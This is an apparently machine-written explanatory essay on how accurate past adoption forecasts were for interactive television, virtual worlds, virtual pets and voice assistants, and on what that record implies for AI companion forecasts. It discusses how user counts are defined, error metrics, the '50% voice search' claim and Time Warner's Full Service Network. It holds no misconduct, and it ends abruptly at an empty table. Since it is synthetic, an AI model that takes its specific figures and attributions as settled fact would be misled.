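# How accurate past forecasts of interactive media adoption were, and what they imply for AI companions

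## The four media, AI companions and what "adoption" means

Interactive media respond to the person using them. Since the early 1990s, companies, market analysts and academics have forecast how many people would adopt four of them: interactive television, virtual worlds, virtual pets and voice assistants. Similar forecasts now exist for AI companions, the chatbots that people turn to for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. These newer forecasts can't be checked until their dates arrive, so the record of the older ones is some of the best evidence available on how far to trust them. That record needs careful interpretation because the products differ and forecasters have meant very different things by "users".

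### Four earlier media

Interactive television let households send requests back through their television sets. The best-known trial, Time Warner Cable's Full Service Network, opened in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida, in December 1994 and eventually served about 4,000 homes. According to NextTV's *Orlando Revisited*, customers could order a film and pause or rewind it, play games against their neighbours, shop from catalogues, check a bank account and order a pizza. Postage stamps were reportedly the most popular purchase. The term later broadened, and by January 2001 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, also listed email and Internet access through the television as interactive television services. In the Federal Register (2001), it asked the public which services the term should cover.

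A virtual world is a place inside a computer network where many people are present at once. *Toward a Definition of "Virtual Worlds"* (Bell, 2008) requires that people act at the same time, that the world continue after any one of them leaves, and that each person control a figure, called an avatar, that acts there. Second Life, which the company Linden Lab ran, and the game World of Warcraft meet these conditions, but Facebook does not. People joined virtual worlds to be with other people and to find things to build, buy and explore.

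Virtual pets are toys or programs that need looking after. The Tamagotchi was a cheap plastic egg on a key chain with a small, crude screen, and Aibo was an expensive robot dog. In *Artificial Pets*, Donath traces their appeal to behaviour more than looks. The pet seems to act on its own, depends on its owner, needs attention often, and develops according to how the owner treats it. Neglect makes it ill or kills it, and owners mourned pets that "died". Pets on a computer screen were far less popular than the key-chain kind, which Donath attributes partly to the computer's off switch, a feature the key-chain pets lacked.

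Voice assistants answer spoken requests. When Amazon (2015) put its Echo speaker on general sale, it advertised the convenience of talking to software named Alexa to get music, news and weather, set timers, make shopping lists and control the lights. But one of the customer reviews Amazon chose to publish called Alexa the first "person" the reviewer talked to in the morning.

### AI companions

Here, an AI companion is any AI system that people use for company, emotional support, friendship or romance. It may be a dedicated app, such as Replika or Character.AI, or a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT.

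Researchers mostly agree on the core of the idea. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines a companion as conversational AI that offers social companionship, whether as a friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner. It is harder to separate companions from assistants, since the same software can do office work and console someone. The two increasingly run on the same underlying systems, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out, so a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by narrowing their scope. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) accepts that some use of ChatGPT is companionship, but evaluates only five apps that are marketed for it.

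Lawmakers have defined AI companions by what a system can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies to systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. A general chatbot could qualify under that wording, whatever its owner intended. The statute excludes customer-service bots, as well as voice-controlled speakers that sustain no relationship and are unlikely to stir the user's emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) considers California's definition slightly broader than New York's, because New York's law also refers to a system's memory of the user and its ability to start a conversation unprompted.

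These differences change the numbers a great deal. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% of the same participants used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" in their own descriptions of the relationship. An unrelated report with the same title, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses an even broader definition. Its figure of 27% of American adult internet users includes people who had used a chatbot only to amuse themselves.

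### How far the comparison holds

Like AI companions, all four older media responded to what the user did, whereas a film or radio programme runs the same way whatever its audience does.

Some of the four media also offered a relationship. Turkle (2000), in *A new kind of object*, grouped the Tamagotchi and the Furby, a talking furry toy, with robots and software as "relational artifacts", meaning objects that respond to people's emotions and display emotions of their own. Children told Turkle that a Furby was "sort of alive", based on how they felt about the toy and how it might feel about them. Voice assistants sometimes took on the same role, though they were not advertised for it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites research in which users with disabilities came to see Alexa as a companion that eased their loneliness. Interactive television did not offer a relationship, and virtual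 worlds offered relationships with other people. Virtual pets are therefore the closest match to AI companions in purpose, and voice assistants are probably the closest in technology.

The practical differences are large.

| Medium | What the user needed | Price | Who else had to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive television | A special set-top box and an upgraded cable line | About $4,500 to supply each box in Orlando (NextTV) | The cable company, film studios, shops |
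| Virtual worlds | A computer and an Internet connection | Second Life had free accounts and a paid tier | Many other users |
| Virtual pets | The pet | Low for a Tamagotchi, high for an Aibo (Donath) | Nobody |
| Voice assistants | A speaker, or a phone with the software | $179.99 for an Echo in 2015 (Amazon) | Nobody, though music services and makers of connected lamps added to its uses |
| AI companions | A phone or computer, which most users already own | Often free, with paid extras | Nobody |

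Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, a page from an investment research firm, reports typical pricing for Character.AI, whose core chat is free and whose paid tier costs $9.99 a month. The last column matters as much as the price. Bell remarked that without users a virtual world would be "an empty data warehouse", so the first person to arrive gets very little, whereas the first user of an AI companion gets the whole product. Both facts make a companion unusually easy to try, but also easy to drop, since the user has bought no device and leaves no group of friends behind. It therefore matters whether a forecast counts people who try a companion or people who keep using one.

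### What a forecast may count

In the spring of 2007, NBA commissioner David Stern said Second Life had six million users. BetaNews' *How Many Users Does Second Life Really Have?* (2007) found that the site's home page listed 6.16 million "residents", but that only 1.62 million of them had logged on in the previous 60 days. Each resident was an account, and one person could hold several.

Clay Shirky, a writer on the social side of the Internet, had already complained about this in a comment on CNNMoney's *Why Second Life Numbers DO Matter* (2007). He wanted to know how many people, as opposed to residents, had ever created an avatar, how many of them had come back 30 or more days later, and how fast the number of returning people was growing. Fox News' *'Second Life' User Numbers Don't Quite Add Up* gave a rough answer. About 1.42 million people had tried Second Life during 2006, and by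 one calculation 135,899 users came back in January 2007. The second figure is approximate because the calculation mixed people with accounts, but it is about a tenth of the first.

An invented product shows how such gaps arise without anyone lying. Wren is a small talking speaker that costs $50. It has a free phone app, which people can use without buying the speaker. Wren went on sale three years ago in a country of 100 million adults.

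| Measure | What it counts | Wren after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | Devices sent to shops | 10 million |
| Units sold | Devices that customers bought | 8 million |
| Installed base | Devices in use today | 4 million |
| Registrants | Accounts ever opened | 20 million |
| Ever use | Share of adults who have used it at least once | 15% (15 million people) |
| Monthly active users | People who used it in the past month | 5 million |
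| Daily use | Share of adults who use it at least once a day | 2% (2 million people) |
| Hours | Total time that people spend with it | 1 million hours a day |
| Money | Subscriptions, at $10 a month from 500,000 people | $60 million a year |

All of these figures are true on the same day. Wren has more registered accounts than people who have tried it because some users forgot a password and opened a second account. Ten million people have tried it but did not use it in the past month. Half of the speakers customers bought have been put away or thrown out.

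Suppose an analyst had written, on the day Wren went on sale, "20 million people will use Wren within three years." The company could count its 20 million accounts and call the forecast exact. A pollster who asked people about daily use would find 2 million users and call it ten times too high. The word "use" allows both readings, and nobody can settle afterwards which one the analyst meant.

Averages have the same weakness. A million hours a day comes to 30 minutes for each daily user (if daily users account for nearly all of it) but 3 minutes for each registrant. The chief executive of Character.AI puts average use at 80 minutes a day, and The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* sets that figure beside 20 million monthly active users. Multiplying the two is safe only if the average covers everyone who opened the app that month, rather than only those who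 opened it that day.

The measures also don't always move in the same direction. In *Second Life hard numbers*, the game designer Raph Koster went through Linden Lab's figures and found that hours of use had dropped steeply from a 2005 high of 40 to 50 a week, while the number of paying residents was still growing each month. A forecast of growth would have looked right for paying residents but wrong for hours of use. AI companions already show a gap between trial and frequent use. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of American adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users.

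### The S-shaped course of adoption

When a new product succeeds, the share of people who have taken it up usually follows an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first, because few people know of the product and early versions are expensive or awkward to use. It speeds up as users show the product to their friends, prices fall and shops stock it. Growth tails off once most of the people who will ever want the product have it. The level at which the curve flattens is called the saturation level, and it varies by product from a few percent of the population to nearly everyone.

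A long-range forecaster most needs to know the saturation level, which is hard to estimate from early sales. If two products have each reached 1% of adults and are doubling every year, their curves look nearly the same at this stage, even if one will stop at 10% and the other at 60%. Extending the early trend doesn't help either, because a product that starts at 1% and doubles every year would reach 128% of adults after seven years. The forecaster has to use other evidence, such as surveys, prices or what happened to similar products, to guess where growth will level off.

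Each measure also follows its own curve. Ever use can hardly fall, because a person who tried Wren once is counted for life, while daily use can fall to zero. A fad therefore produces an S-curve in ever use and a hump in daily use, and a forecaster who tracks only ever use will miss when people stop using the product.

### Who makes the forecasts

Sellers forecast their own markets, and well before customers buy, they need investors, partners and shops to believe that customers will. In a forecast that was also a sales pitch, a Time Warner executive told a cable industry luncheon in June 1993 that the company's conversion to video on demand should be complete by 1998, and added that its rivals, the telephone companies, were "talking about 20 years" (account preserved by Elon University). Jenkins (2007), in *get a second life*, summarised a similar point by Shirky, that part of the hype about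 Second Life came from powerful groups with an interest in sending out press releases about their own projects there.

Market research firms sell reports, subscriptions and advice. Many of their clients sell the product being forecast or invest in it. The firms often give the headline number away because press coverage of it advertises the full report. Clients buy the report years before anyone can tell whether the number was right.

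Expert panels usually answer to the university, research institute or government body that asked for their views. Members may get a small fee, but they mostly gain or lose standing among colleagues, and an interesting argument can help their standing as much as a correct date. Many panels also make forecasts too vague to check against later counts. Turkle's 2000 essay perceptively foresaw "ubiquitous relational artifacts" in the coming century, but it gave no number or specific year that could be scored.

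Forecasting platforms are websites where many people put probabilities on the same question. On some, such as Metaculus, forecasters earn points, rank and sometimes prizes; on prediction markets they win or lose money. Both reward accuracy after the event, which should help. However, platforms have existed for a much shorter time than the other forecasters and have asked few questions about products like these. Each question also needs resolution criteria, a stated rule and data source for judging the answer. Someone asking about Wren would have to decide before the question opens whether 20 million accounts would count as a yes.

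## How to score an old adoption forecast

Forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s rarely came with resolution criteria. Anyone scoring one now has to decide what it meant while already knowing what happened, and can easily pick the reading that makes the forecaster look foolish or wise. Working in a fixed order makes this harder.

1. Choose a rule for collecting forecasts before looking at any outcomes. "Every forecast in this archive that gives a number and a year" is a rule, but "famous forecasts" isn't.
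2. Find the original wording, since people who repeat a forecast often drop its conditions or move its date.
3. Identify the quantity, the population and the date. If the wording allows two readings, write down both.
4. Find an outcome series that counts the same quantity, in the same population, at the same date.
5. Compute the error.
6. List the forecasts that nobody can judge, with the reason for each.

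Scoring a forecast is slow even when someone wrote the question to be checkable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert forecaster to settle 100 recent questions by hand, and each took 13 minutes on average. A forecast in a 1995 magazine will usually take much longer, because the scorer has to reconstruct the question first.

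### Measures of error

In the table, F is the forecast and A is the outcome. The example uses Wren, the invented speaker. An analyst forecast that 5% of adults would use it daily after three years, and 2% did. For the pinball loss, q is the value the forecaster named and τ is the probability they gave that the outcome would fall below q.

| Measure | Formula | Wren: forecast 5%, outcome 2% |
|---|---|---|
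| Forecast-to-outcome ratio | F ÷ A | 2.5 |
| Log error | ln(F ÷ A) | 0.92 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(F ÷ (1 − F)) − ln(A ÷ (1 − A)) | 0.95 |
| Timing error | Year reached − year forecast | 4 years, if daily use reaches 5% in year seven |
| Pinball loss | τ × (A − q) if A is at or above q; (1 − τ) × (q − A) if A is below q | 0.75 points if τ was 75%; 2.25 points if τ was 25% |

The ratio of forecast to outcome is the easiest measure to read, but its average can mislead. A forecast that was twice too high (2.0) and one that was twice too low (0.5) average 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to forecast too high. Their log errors, +0.69 and −0.69, average zero, which correctly shows no bias but hides that both forecasts were off by a factor of two. A scorer should therefore also average the log errors with their signs removed. Neither the ratio nor the log error works if the outcome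 was zero, as it is for a service that never launched.

Both are also misleading near 100%. Suppose a forecaster expects 99% of homes to have a device and 90% get it. The ratio is 1.1, which looks excellent, yet ten times as many homes went without as the forecaster expected. The difference in log-odds reflects this large error, at 2.4. Near zero, the log-odds difference almost equals the log error, as the Wren row shows. But it magnifies noise at the extremes. In a poll of 1,000 people, the gap between 1% and 0.5% is five respondents, but it moves the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as a fall from 50% to a third.

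Timing error suits forecasts of the form "half of homes by 1998". How much a delay matters depends on how fast use was growing. If use doubles every year, a forecast that is one year early predicts twice the actual level. If use levels off at 40% of adults, a forecast of 42% is nearly perfect, but its timing error is infinite because use never reaches 42%. When use has not yet reached the forecast level, the scorer can only record the error as "at least" a certain number of years. Daily use can also pass the forecast level and then fall back, so a small timing error may hide the fact that the product was a fad.

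Pinball loss scores forecasts that give a range of values with probabilities attached, and it rewards forecasters for stating their real beliefs. Suppose q is the value a forecaster gives for the outcome's τ quantile. Raising q slightly adds (1 − τ) per unit to the loss when the outcome lands below q and subtracts τ per unit when it lands above. These changes balance on average only when the chance of landing below q is exactly τ, so a forecaster who reports a number other than the one they believe expects a larger loss. But the loss is in the units of the forecast, so one miss on a market of hundreds of millions will outweigh fifty misses on markets of thousands unless the scorer first takes logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes.

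### "50% of all searches will be voice by 2020"

This claim shows how much of the work of scoring a forecast comes before applying any formula. It began with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search engine Baidu. On 17 September 2014 he told a deep learning meetup that Baidu expected speech or images to make up "50 percent of queries" in five years. He also said that one in ten Baidu queries already came through speech, according to VentureBeat (2014).

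Most later accounts trace the claim to an interview that Ng gave Fast Company the same month. The article was probably "Inside Baidu's Plan to Beat Google by Taking Search Out of the Text Era", which ArnoldIT's blog post *AI, Aiyaiiii* (2014) had mocked by 26 September. Clark, who writes about search engine optimisation, and the marketing agency Adviso, in *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019), both quote the key passage, in which Ng expects images and speech together to make up at least half of all searches in five years if progress continues at its current rate. At the time, about 10% of Baidu's queries were by voice and far fewer were by image.

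That condition doesn't fit the 50% figure very well. According to Adviso, Baidu's voice search was two years old, so its share had risen about five points a year, to about 10%. Five more years at that pace gives 35%. To reach 50%, the share had to grow by 38% every year, or image search had to make up the difference.

It is also unclear whose searches Ng meant. In the Fast Company passage, Ng refers to "all searches", but Fergusson, on the blog of BrightEdge, a marketing software company, quotes him as saying "our queries", which would limit the forecast to Baidu. Search Engine Watch's *Baidu Building Powerful Computer Cluster*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made nearly the same forecast, that voice and image searches would overtake text within five years. Clark and Adviso are confident that Ng's forecast concerned only Baidu or China, and they may be right,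 but the passage they quote doesn't establish this.

The forecast had lost its reference to images by April 2016, when Ravleen Beeston, who ran UK sales for Microsoft's Bing Ads, told advertisers in *Speaking the truth* to expect at least half of all searches to be by voice by 2020 (Beeston, 2016). This was six weeks before the slides that are usually blamed, which were part of a widely read annual presentation by Mary Meeker, an analyst at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Her *2016 Internet Trends Report* presented voice as a fast-growing replacement for typing (Meeker, 2016). Two days later, Netimperative (2016) summarised the forecast from the slides, correctly including images and crediting Ng, but gave the deadline as 2020. infoDOCKET (2016) passed on a press summary that began "In five years" and didn't mention 2014, so a reader would have counted the five years from the wrong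 date.

Others then credited the forecast to Comscore, a firm that measures online audiences. An undated trade article, Bizibl's *Just say it*, does so and shares several sentences almost word for word with Beeston's. Microsoft Advertising also credited Comscore on its own site. The measurement firm's name made the number sound like research. When Clark emailed Comscore in January 2020, the firm replied that it had never published the forecast and pointed to Ng. Asked what it had done to correct the error, it answered, "We explain whenever anyone asks".

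| Version | What it counts | Whose searches | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng at the meetup, September 2014 | Speech or images, 50% | Not stated | September 2019 |
| Ng in Fast Company, September 2014 | Speech or images, at least 50%, if progress continues | "All searches" | September 2019 |
| Ng as Fergusson quotes the forecast | Speech and images, 50% | Baidu's | Within five years |
| Beeston, April 2016 | Voice, at least 50% | All | 2020 |
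| Netimperative, June 2016 | Voice or images, at least 50% | All online | 2020 |
| infoDOCKET, June 2016 | Images or speech, at least 50% | All | 2021, if counted from publication |
| Bizibl, undated | Voice, 50% | All | 2020 |

None of these versions can be checked against a matching series of outcome data. Google's Search Console shows website owners which searches led people to their pages, but it doesn't separate spoken queries from typed ones, and it leaves out searches that Google Assistant answers aloud (Search Engine Land, *Google Search Console doesn’t show data for featured snippets*). Site owners had asked for a voice filter for years, but in May 2019 Google's John Mueller told them that, given the choice, he would have the team work on other things first (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google John Mueller*, 2019). Google may well have the numbers, but Adviso found that neither Google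 nor Baidu had recently published voice's share of searches.

The term "voice search" is loose too. Adviso distinguishes searches, such as asking Siri for the capital of Panama, from commands, such as telling Alexa to turn off the kitchen light. Surveys and company announcements often count both. They also tend to count people rather than searches. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* cites an Adobe survey in which 48% of consumers used voice search. That is close to a forecast of 50%, but the 48% includes anyone who asks one question aloud and types the next hundred.

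The available data put rough bounds on the voice-only version. In 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that 20% of searches were by voice. The search analysis firm SISTRIX notes that this figure covered Google's app and Android in the US, and that Google counts commands such as setting an alarm as searches. People seldom talk to desktop computers, so the share across all devices was probably below 20% that year. SISTRIX then surveyed voice use in four countries, with 26,720 answers in December 2017 and 7,620 in November 2019, and found no significant growth. Those surveys also counted people rather than searches, so existing users could have been making more of their searches by voice without the surveys showing it.

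A jump to 50% is hard to believe, though. Adviso cites a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American mobile users in which 40% never used voice for searches or commands, and only 23% did so daily. If everyone searched equally often, the other 60% would have had to do five out of every six of their searches by voice for half of all searches to be spoken. Even if they searched twice as often as the people who never used voice, they would have had to do two out of three by voice.

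If voice made up 20% of searches in 2020, the popular claim has a forecast-to-outcome ratio of 2.5, a log error of 0.92 and a difference in log-odds of 1.39. ICS-digital gives an unsourced estimate of 13% for 2019, which would raise the ratio to 3.8. The evidence shows at most that the claim was too high, probably by a factor of two or more.

Ng's own forecast should go on the list of those that nobody can judge. SISTRIX says Ng "wasn't right at all", but its evidence is that Baidu no longer led the Chinese voice search market, which doesn't show how many searches were spoken. Ng's forecast also included image searches from the start, and none of these figures include them.

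### The romantic companion question

A forecast can be impossible to score even when it comes from a platform built for scoring. In May 2021, MaxR asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how large the customer base of a single romantic AI companion would get before 2025 (*What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, 2021). Eighty-three people made forecasts before the question closed in July 2023. Their median was 5.84 million customers. They gave a 25% chance of fewer than 1.08 million, a 25% chance of more than 23.6 million, and a 21.2% chance of more than 30 million, where the scale ended. In February 2025, the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

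Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two labels for voided questions. It uses "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them, and "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or nobody published the information. MaxR's question closed as "Ambiguous" under these rules, so the administrators apparently couldn't establish the number.

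Fortune (2024) reported that Replika had 2 million users, including 500,000 who paid. Manifold's *Will there be an AI Companion app* cites 10 million registered Replika users in January 2022. The magazine Worth says more than 650 million people developed an attachment to Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, but doesn't explain how they were counted. The table scores the Metaculus forecast against each figure. The last column averages the pinball losses for the 25%, 50% and 75% values.

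| Reading of "customer base" | Outcome | Ratio of median forecast to outcome | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's paying subscribers (Fortune) | 0.5 million | 11.7 | 2.96 million |
| Replika's users (Fortune) | 2 million | 2.9 | 2.52 million |
| Replika's registrants (Manifold) | 10 million | 0.58 | 2.57 million |
| People attached to Xiaoice (Worth) | 650 million | 0.009 | 318 million |

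Depending on the reading, the same forecast was nearly twelve times too high or more than a hundred times too low. The pinball losses in the first three rows are similar because the forecasters' range was wide enough to make all three outcomes unsurprising. An accountant would naturally choose the first reading. But many companion apps are free, and a company that wants to impress investors will readily count all its users as customers.

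"Romantic" is also hard to score. Some people used Replika for romance and others didn't, and by 2024 its maker had moved the romantic functions to a separate platform, as Fortune notes. To score "largest," someone must compare every app on the market, and outsiders can do that only with measures they can observe. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) covers 110 companion platforms and estimates 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, but that isn't a count of customers, because one person may make dozens of visits.

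Better wording would have helped with some of this. Metaculus' *How many customers will make up the biggest paying customer base* (2021), a similar question about AI assistants posted three weeks later, at least specifies that customers must pay. Manifold's question defines users as monthly active users and excludes general messaging apps that add a companion. Even so, one of the first commenters asked whether Character.AI would count. No wording can make a private company publish its subscriber numbers, so a question like this also needs a rule for what happens if its data source stops publishing.

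Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues compare this rate with that of their own automatically written questions, of which an expert checked 100 and voided three. All three lacked data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection and two because the named source had never published the figure. Questions about companion apps are probably voided more often than average, since the companies hold most of the data.

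### Which forecasts get into the sample

Metaculus doesn't score voided questions, so the 5.84 million doesn't affect anyone's record there. Other forecasts drop out because people forget them, and people are more likely to remember spectacular failures. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasts were at least twice too high. Journalists later recall half of those 40, because they make good stories, and one in thirty of the rest. Of the 22 forecasts they recall, 20 (91%) are bad misses, although the true rate was 40%. Interviewing more journalists would add forecasts to the list but wouldn't remove this bias.

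The SISTRIX article is a small list of this kind. It discusses two forecasts, Ng's and one from the research firm Gartner about browsing without a screen, and advises readers, "Don't trust the forecaster". The author included both because he or she thought them wrong, and would have had no reason to debunk a cautious voice forecast that came true. The article is useful evidence about these two forecasts, but it can't show how often voice forecasts fail.

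An archive that collects predictions whether or not they came true is a better place to start. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, hosted by Elon University, has a record for each prediction. In a typical one, GTE, a telephone company that ran an early interactive television service, projected that up to 60% of US households would have interactive TV by 2003. The record lists the predictor, the date, the topic, the publication, the surrounding passage and whether the words are a quotation or a paraphrase, but it has no field for the outcome. A scorer could take every record under the subtopic "TV/Films/Video" that gives a number and a year. That sample wouldn't depend on which forecasts turned out to be wrong.

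The two kinds of sample would probably differ most in their share of moderate forecasts, which an archive can include but a list of failures leaves out. An archive is selective too. The GTE forecast reached the database through an article in Wired, and magazines are more likely to print bold predictions than dull ones, so overshooting in such a sample may partly reflect editors' preferences.

Scorers should also check the records against their sources. This record names Jerry Barlow, a consultant to GTE's service, as the predictor, but the article attributes the projection to GTE and only paraphrases it. The record gives the date as 1 January 1995, but its web address points to Wired's seventh issue of that year. The words "up to" matter most because, taken literally, they mean any share from 0% to 60% would fulfil the forecast. A scorer who enters it as a flat 60% should say so.

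Repetition can distort a sample from either source. A search for voice forecasts would turn up the 50% claim under Ng, Bing Ads, Meeker and Comscore. This is one forecast repeated, so it should count once, in its earliest wording, rather than as four independent experts making the same mistake.

Missing outcomes can also bias the score in the other direction. Companies publish user numbers while they're growing and tend to stop when they aren't, so the forecasts that can't be scored may have failed more often than the rest. SISTRIX drew that inference when Google released no new voice figures for three and a half years after 2016. The suspicion is reasonable, though companies keep good numbers secret too. A scorer can account for this by reporting a range. Suppose 25 of 40 forecasts can be scored, and 15 of those 25, or 60%, were too high. The share for all 40 could be anywhere from 38%,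 if none of the other 15 was too high, to 75%, if all of them were.

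## Interactive television forecasts and what happened

Most of the companies that forecast interactive television in the 1990s were also trying to build it. Their trials left records of costs, orders and delays, so a reader can check forecasts for this medium against more than the final number of users.

### The Full Service Network

Time Warner announced the Full Service Network in January 1993. It planned to have the network running by the end of that year and to offer it to homes in early 1994, according to Tech Monitor. In March 1994, a month before the first households were due to join, the company postponed the start to the fourth quarter (Los Angeles Times, *Time Warner Delays Information Superhighway Test*, 1994). The cable division's head of technology blamed late custom chips and software that proved "more complex than we had envisioned" (The Moscow Times, *'Infobahn' Still a Distant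 Prospect*).

*Time Warner delivers full-service video network* (Kotelly, 1995) reports that six homes were connected at the launch in December 1994. *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (Kim, 1999) reports that 62 homes were connected in June 1995 and that the trial reached the planned 4,000 only around the middle of 1996. The first homes therefore joined about eight months late, and the trial reached full size about two years late.

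The work was hard because the system had to send each viewer a separate stream, whereas an ordinary cable channel sends one signal to everybody. In Orlando, a customer chose a film from an on-screen menu, and the box sent the request back up the cable. A computer at the cable company's local centre then read the film from its disks and sent a digital stream to that home. Pausing the film stopped only that stream. Time Warner therefore had to buy enough computers, storage and line capacity for everyone who might want a film on the same evening.

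Time Warner's early estimate, reported in Tech Monitor, was $800 to $950 a home: about $300 for switching and storage, $300 to $350 for the box, and $200 to $300 for better cable lines. The Orlando boxes cost about $4,500 each. The trial also needed nine supercomputers at $500,000 each, according to Higham in *Public's appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future*. That is $1,125 a home, nearly four times the budget for switching and storage. Press reports cited by NextTV put the cost of the whole trial at $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 a home. This range is a poor guide to the cost of a national service because it includes designs and software that Time Warner had to pay for only once. The company made that argument in 1994, when it said mass production would eventually bring the cost down to about $300 per subscriber.

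Households bought films, at about $2.95 each, four or five times as often as cable customers elsewhere bought pay-per-view films, which start at times the cable company sets. But they had little interest in buying luxury goods, and Higham notes that the margins on pizza and stamps could never pay for the equipment. About a tenth of homes paid an extra $1.95 or $3.95 a month for news on demand. One customer quoted in Florida Trend's *An Expensive Experiment* called the service "a dream come true" but would not pay more than $10 a month for it on top of her $24 cable bill.

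Time Warner announced the closure in April 1997. Time, a magazine the company owned, wrote that the network may have been "the most expensive pizza-delivery system ever invented".

### How many homes would have it

A 1995 Wired article, preserved by Elon University, describes a plan by the network's president, Tom Feige, to supply it to 85% of Time Warner's 9 million subscribers, or 7.65 million homes, by 1998. The network closed before then, so the outcome was zero and the ratio of forecast to outcome is undefined. The forecast was about 1,900 times the 4,000 homes in the trial.

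The forecast can be read more favorably if "the network" meant only the upgraded cable lines, which were much cheaper. They cost under $150 for each home the line passes, according to a paper in the National Research Council's *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997). Judging the forecast on that reading would require a count of Time Warner homes with upgraded lines in 1998.

Feige's second forecast in the same article, that the boxes would sell for less than $500 within two years, came true. When the trial was about two years old, Time Warner ordered a million digital boxes at about $400 each. The new box could in principle do everything the Orlando one did, but the service that cheap boxes were supposed to make possible didn't follow. Florida Trend reported that the company would start with a program guide and films shown at scheduled times, and Feige admitted that the computers storing the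 films still cost too much.

GTE projected that up to 60% of US households would have interactive television by 2003, when it already had years of sales data. *Interactive Television* (Flower, 1995) reports that GTE's own service, Main Street, was available to about half a million homes and had 4,000 customers, or 0.8%. GTE had also learned to distrust what people said they wanted. Focus groups had asked for an on-screen shopping centre, and the company built one, but "no one watched it", according to its consultant in the Elon University record.

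There is no agreed count of interactive television households for 2003, and the closest substitute is the number of homes able to order video on demand. Cablefax's *VOD Satellite Killer or Bundle Filler* gives almost 8 million for Comcast, the largest cable company, at the end of 2003, or about 7% of US households. The Media Leader's *US DVR Households To Increase* reports a national estimate from the research firm Magna Global, but for the end of 2006. It is 29.8 million, or about 26% of households. The national figure for 2003 must lie between these two, so GTE's 60%, if read as an unqualified forecast, was between 2.3 and 8 times too high.

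Even these figures overstate use of the technology, because they include homes that never ordered anything. Cablefax treats Comcast's 4 million monthly orders as "a 50% penetration rate", but that is an average of half an order per customer. Customers in Philadelphia were each ordering more than a dozen times a month, so probably far fewer than half of the 8 million used the service. However, GTE's forecast may have been close if on-screen program guides count as interactive television, and its wording doesn't exclude them.

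Plans with shorter deadlines failed sooner. According to Flower, in early 1995 the cable company Cablevision intended to bring video on demand to all its customers that year, and its larger rival TCI expected to have all its customers on a fully interactive network by the end of 1996. Cablevision did not launch its two-way digital service until 2001. The head of Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, predicted in 1995 that within five years viewers would choose when to watch programmes instead of following the networks' schedules. Kim records that Bell Atlantic's trials faded away around 1997 without official comment.

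### How much money it would make

Jack Myers, a publisher of research on the media business, made two very different forecasts for 2006. At a conference sponsored by Myers's company, apparently around 1999, Myers said a business worth about $700 million could grow to as much as $28 billion by 2006, according to Next TV's *Conference Speakers Love Interactive TV*. The $28 billion was a ceiling, like GTE's "up to" figure. A later Myers report, summarised by The Media Leader, forecast $7.7 billion for the same year. It put actual revenue at $129 million in 1999 and $302 million in 2000, so the $700 million starting point had also been far too high.

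| Myers's later forecast, US revenue | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and program guides | $20 million | $58 million | $215 million | $400 million |
| Shopping | $18 million | $60 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| Subscriptions | $340 million | $950 million | $4,000 million | $6,800 million |
| Total | $378 million | $1,068 million | $4,465 million | $7,700 million |

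The report called it "dangerous and irresponsible to project aggressively" without market experience, but its own table shows revenue growing twentyfold in five years, or 83% a year. In a separate Myers survey of media executives, companies selling interactive services were very optimistic, but the cable operators, who would have to pay for the equipment, were sceptical.

Myers's total for 2006 can't be checked directly because no outcome data cover the same categories. Cable companies sold video on demand inside packages of digital channels, so anyone scoring the forecast would have to decide how much of each bill was "interactive". Only the advertising forecast can be roughly checked. An analyst told Cablefax in 2006 that video-on-demand advertising had been worth about $50 million in 2005, and that even this was probably too high. Myers had forecast $215 million for that year, 4.3 times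 as much, though for a broader category.

Around 2000, Forrester Research, a market research firm, made the far bolder forecast that "smarter" television would create $25 billion in new revenue within five years. Sound & Vision's *'90s Interactive Hallucination Turns Real* splits the money for 2005 into $7 billion from subscribers, $17 billion from advertisers and $23 billion from commerce. The first two total $24 billion, so the $25 billion probably excludes the goods sold. For the same year, Forrester's advertising figure was 79 times Myers's and its commerce figure 92 times. Some of that gap may exist because Forrester counted the full price of the goods and Myers only the industry's share. Their subscription forecasts, which could extrapolate from existing revenue, differed by a factor of only 1.75.

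Forrester's forecasts of devices are easier to score. It expected 53 million users of personal video recorders, such as TiVo, by 2005. Magna Global counted 18.7 million recorder homes at the end of 2006, or 16.9% of homes with television. HispanicAd cites a similar estimate from eMarketer. If "users" meant households, as in the rest of Forrester's list, the forecast was at least 2.8 times too high. If it meant people, then at 2.5 people per home there were about 47 million users by the end of 2006, and the forecast was only slightly early.

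| Forecast | Due | Nearest outcome | Forecast-to-outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
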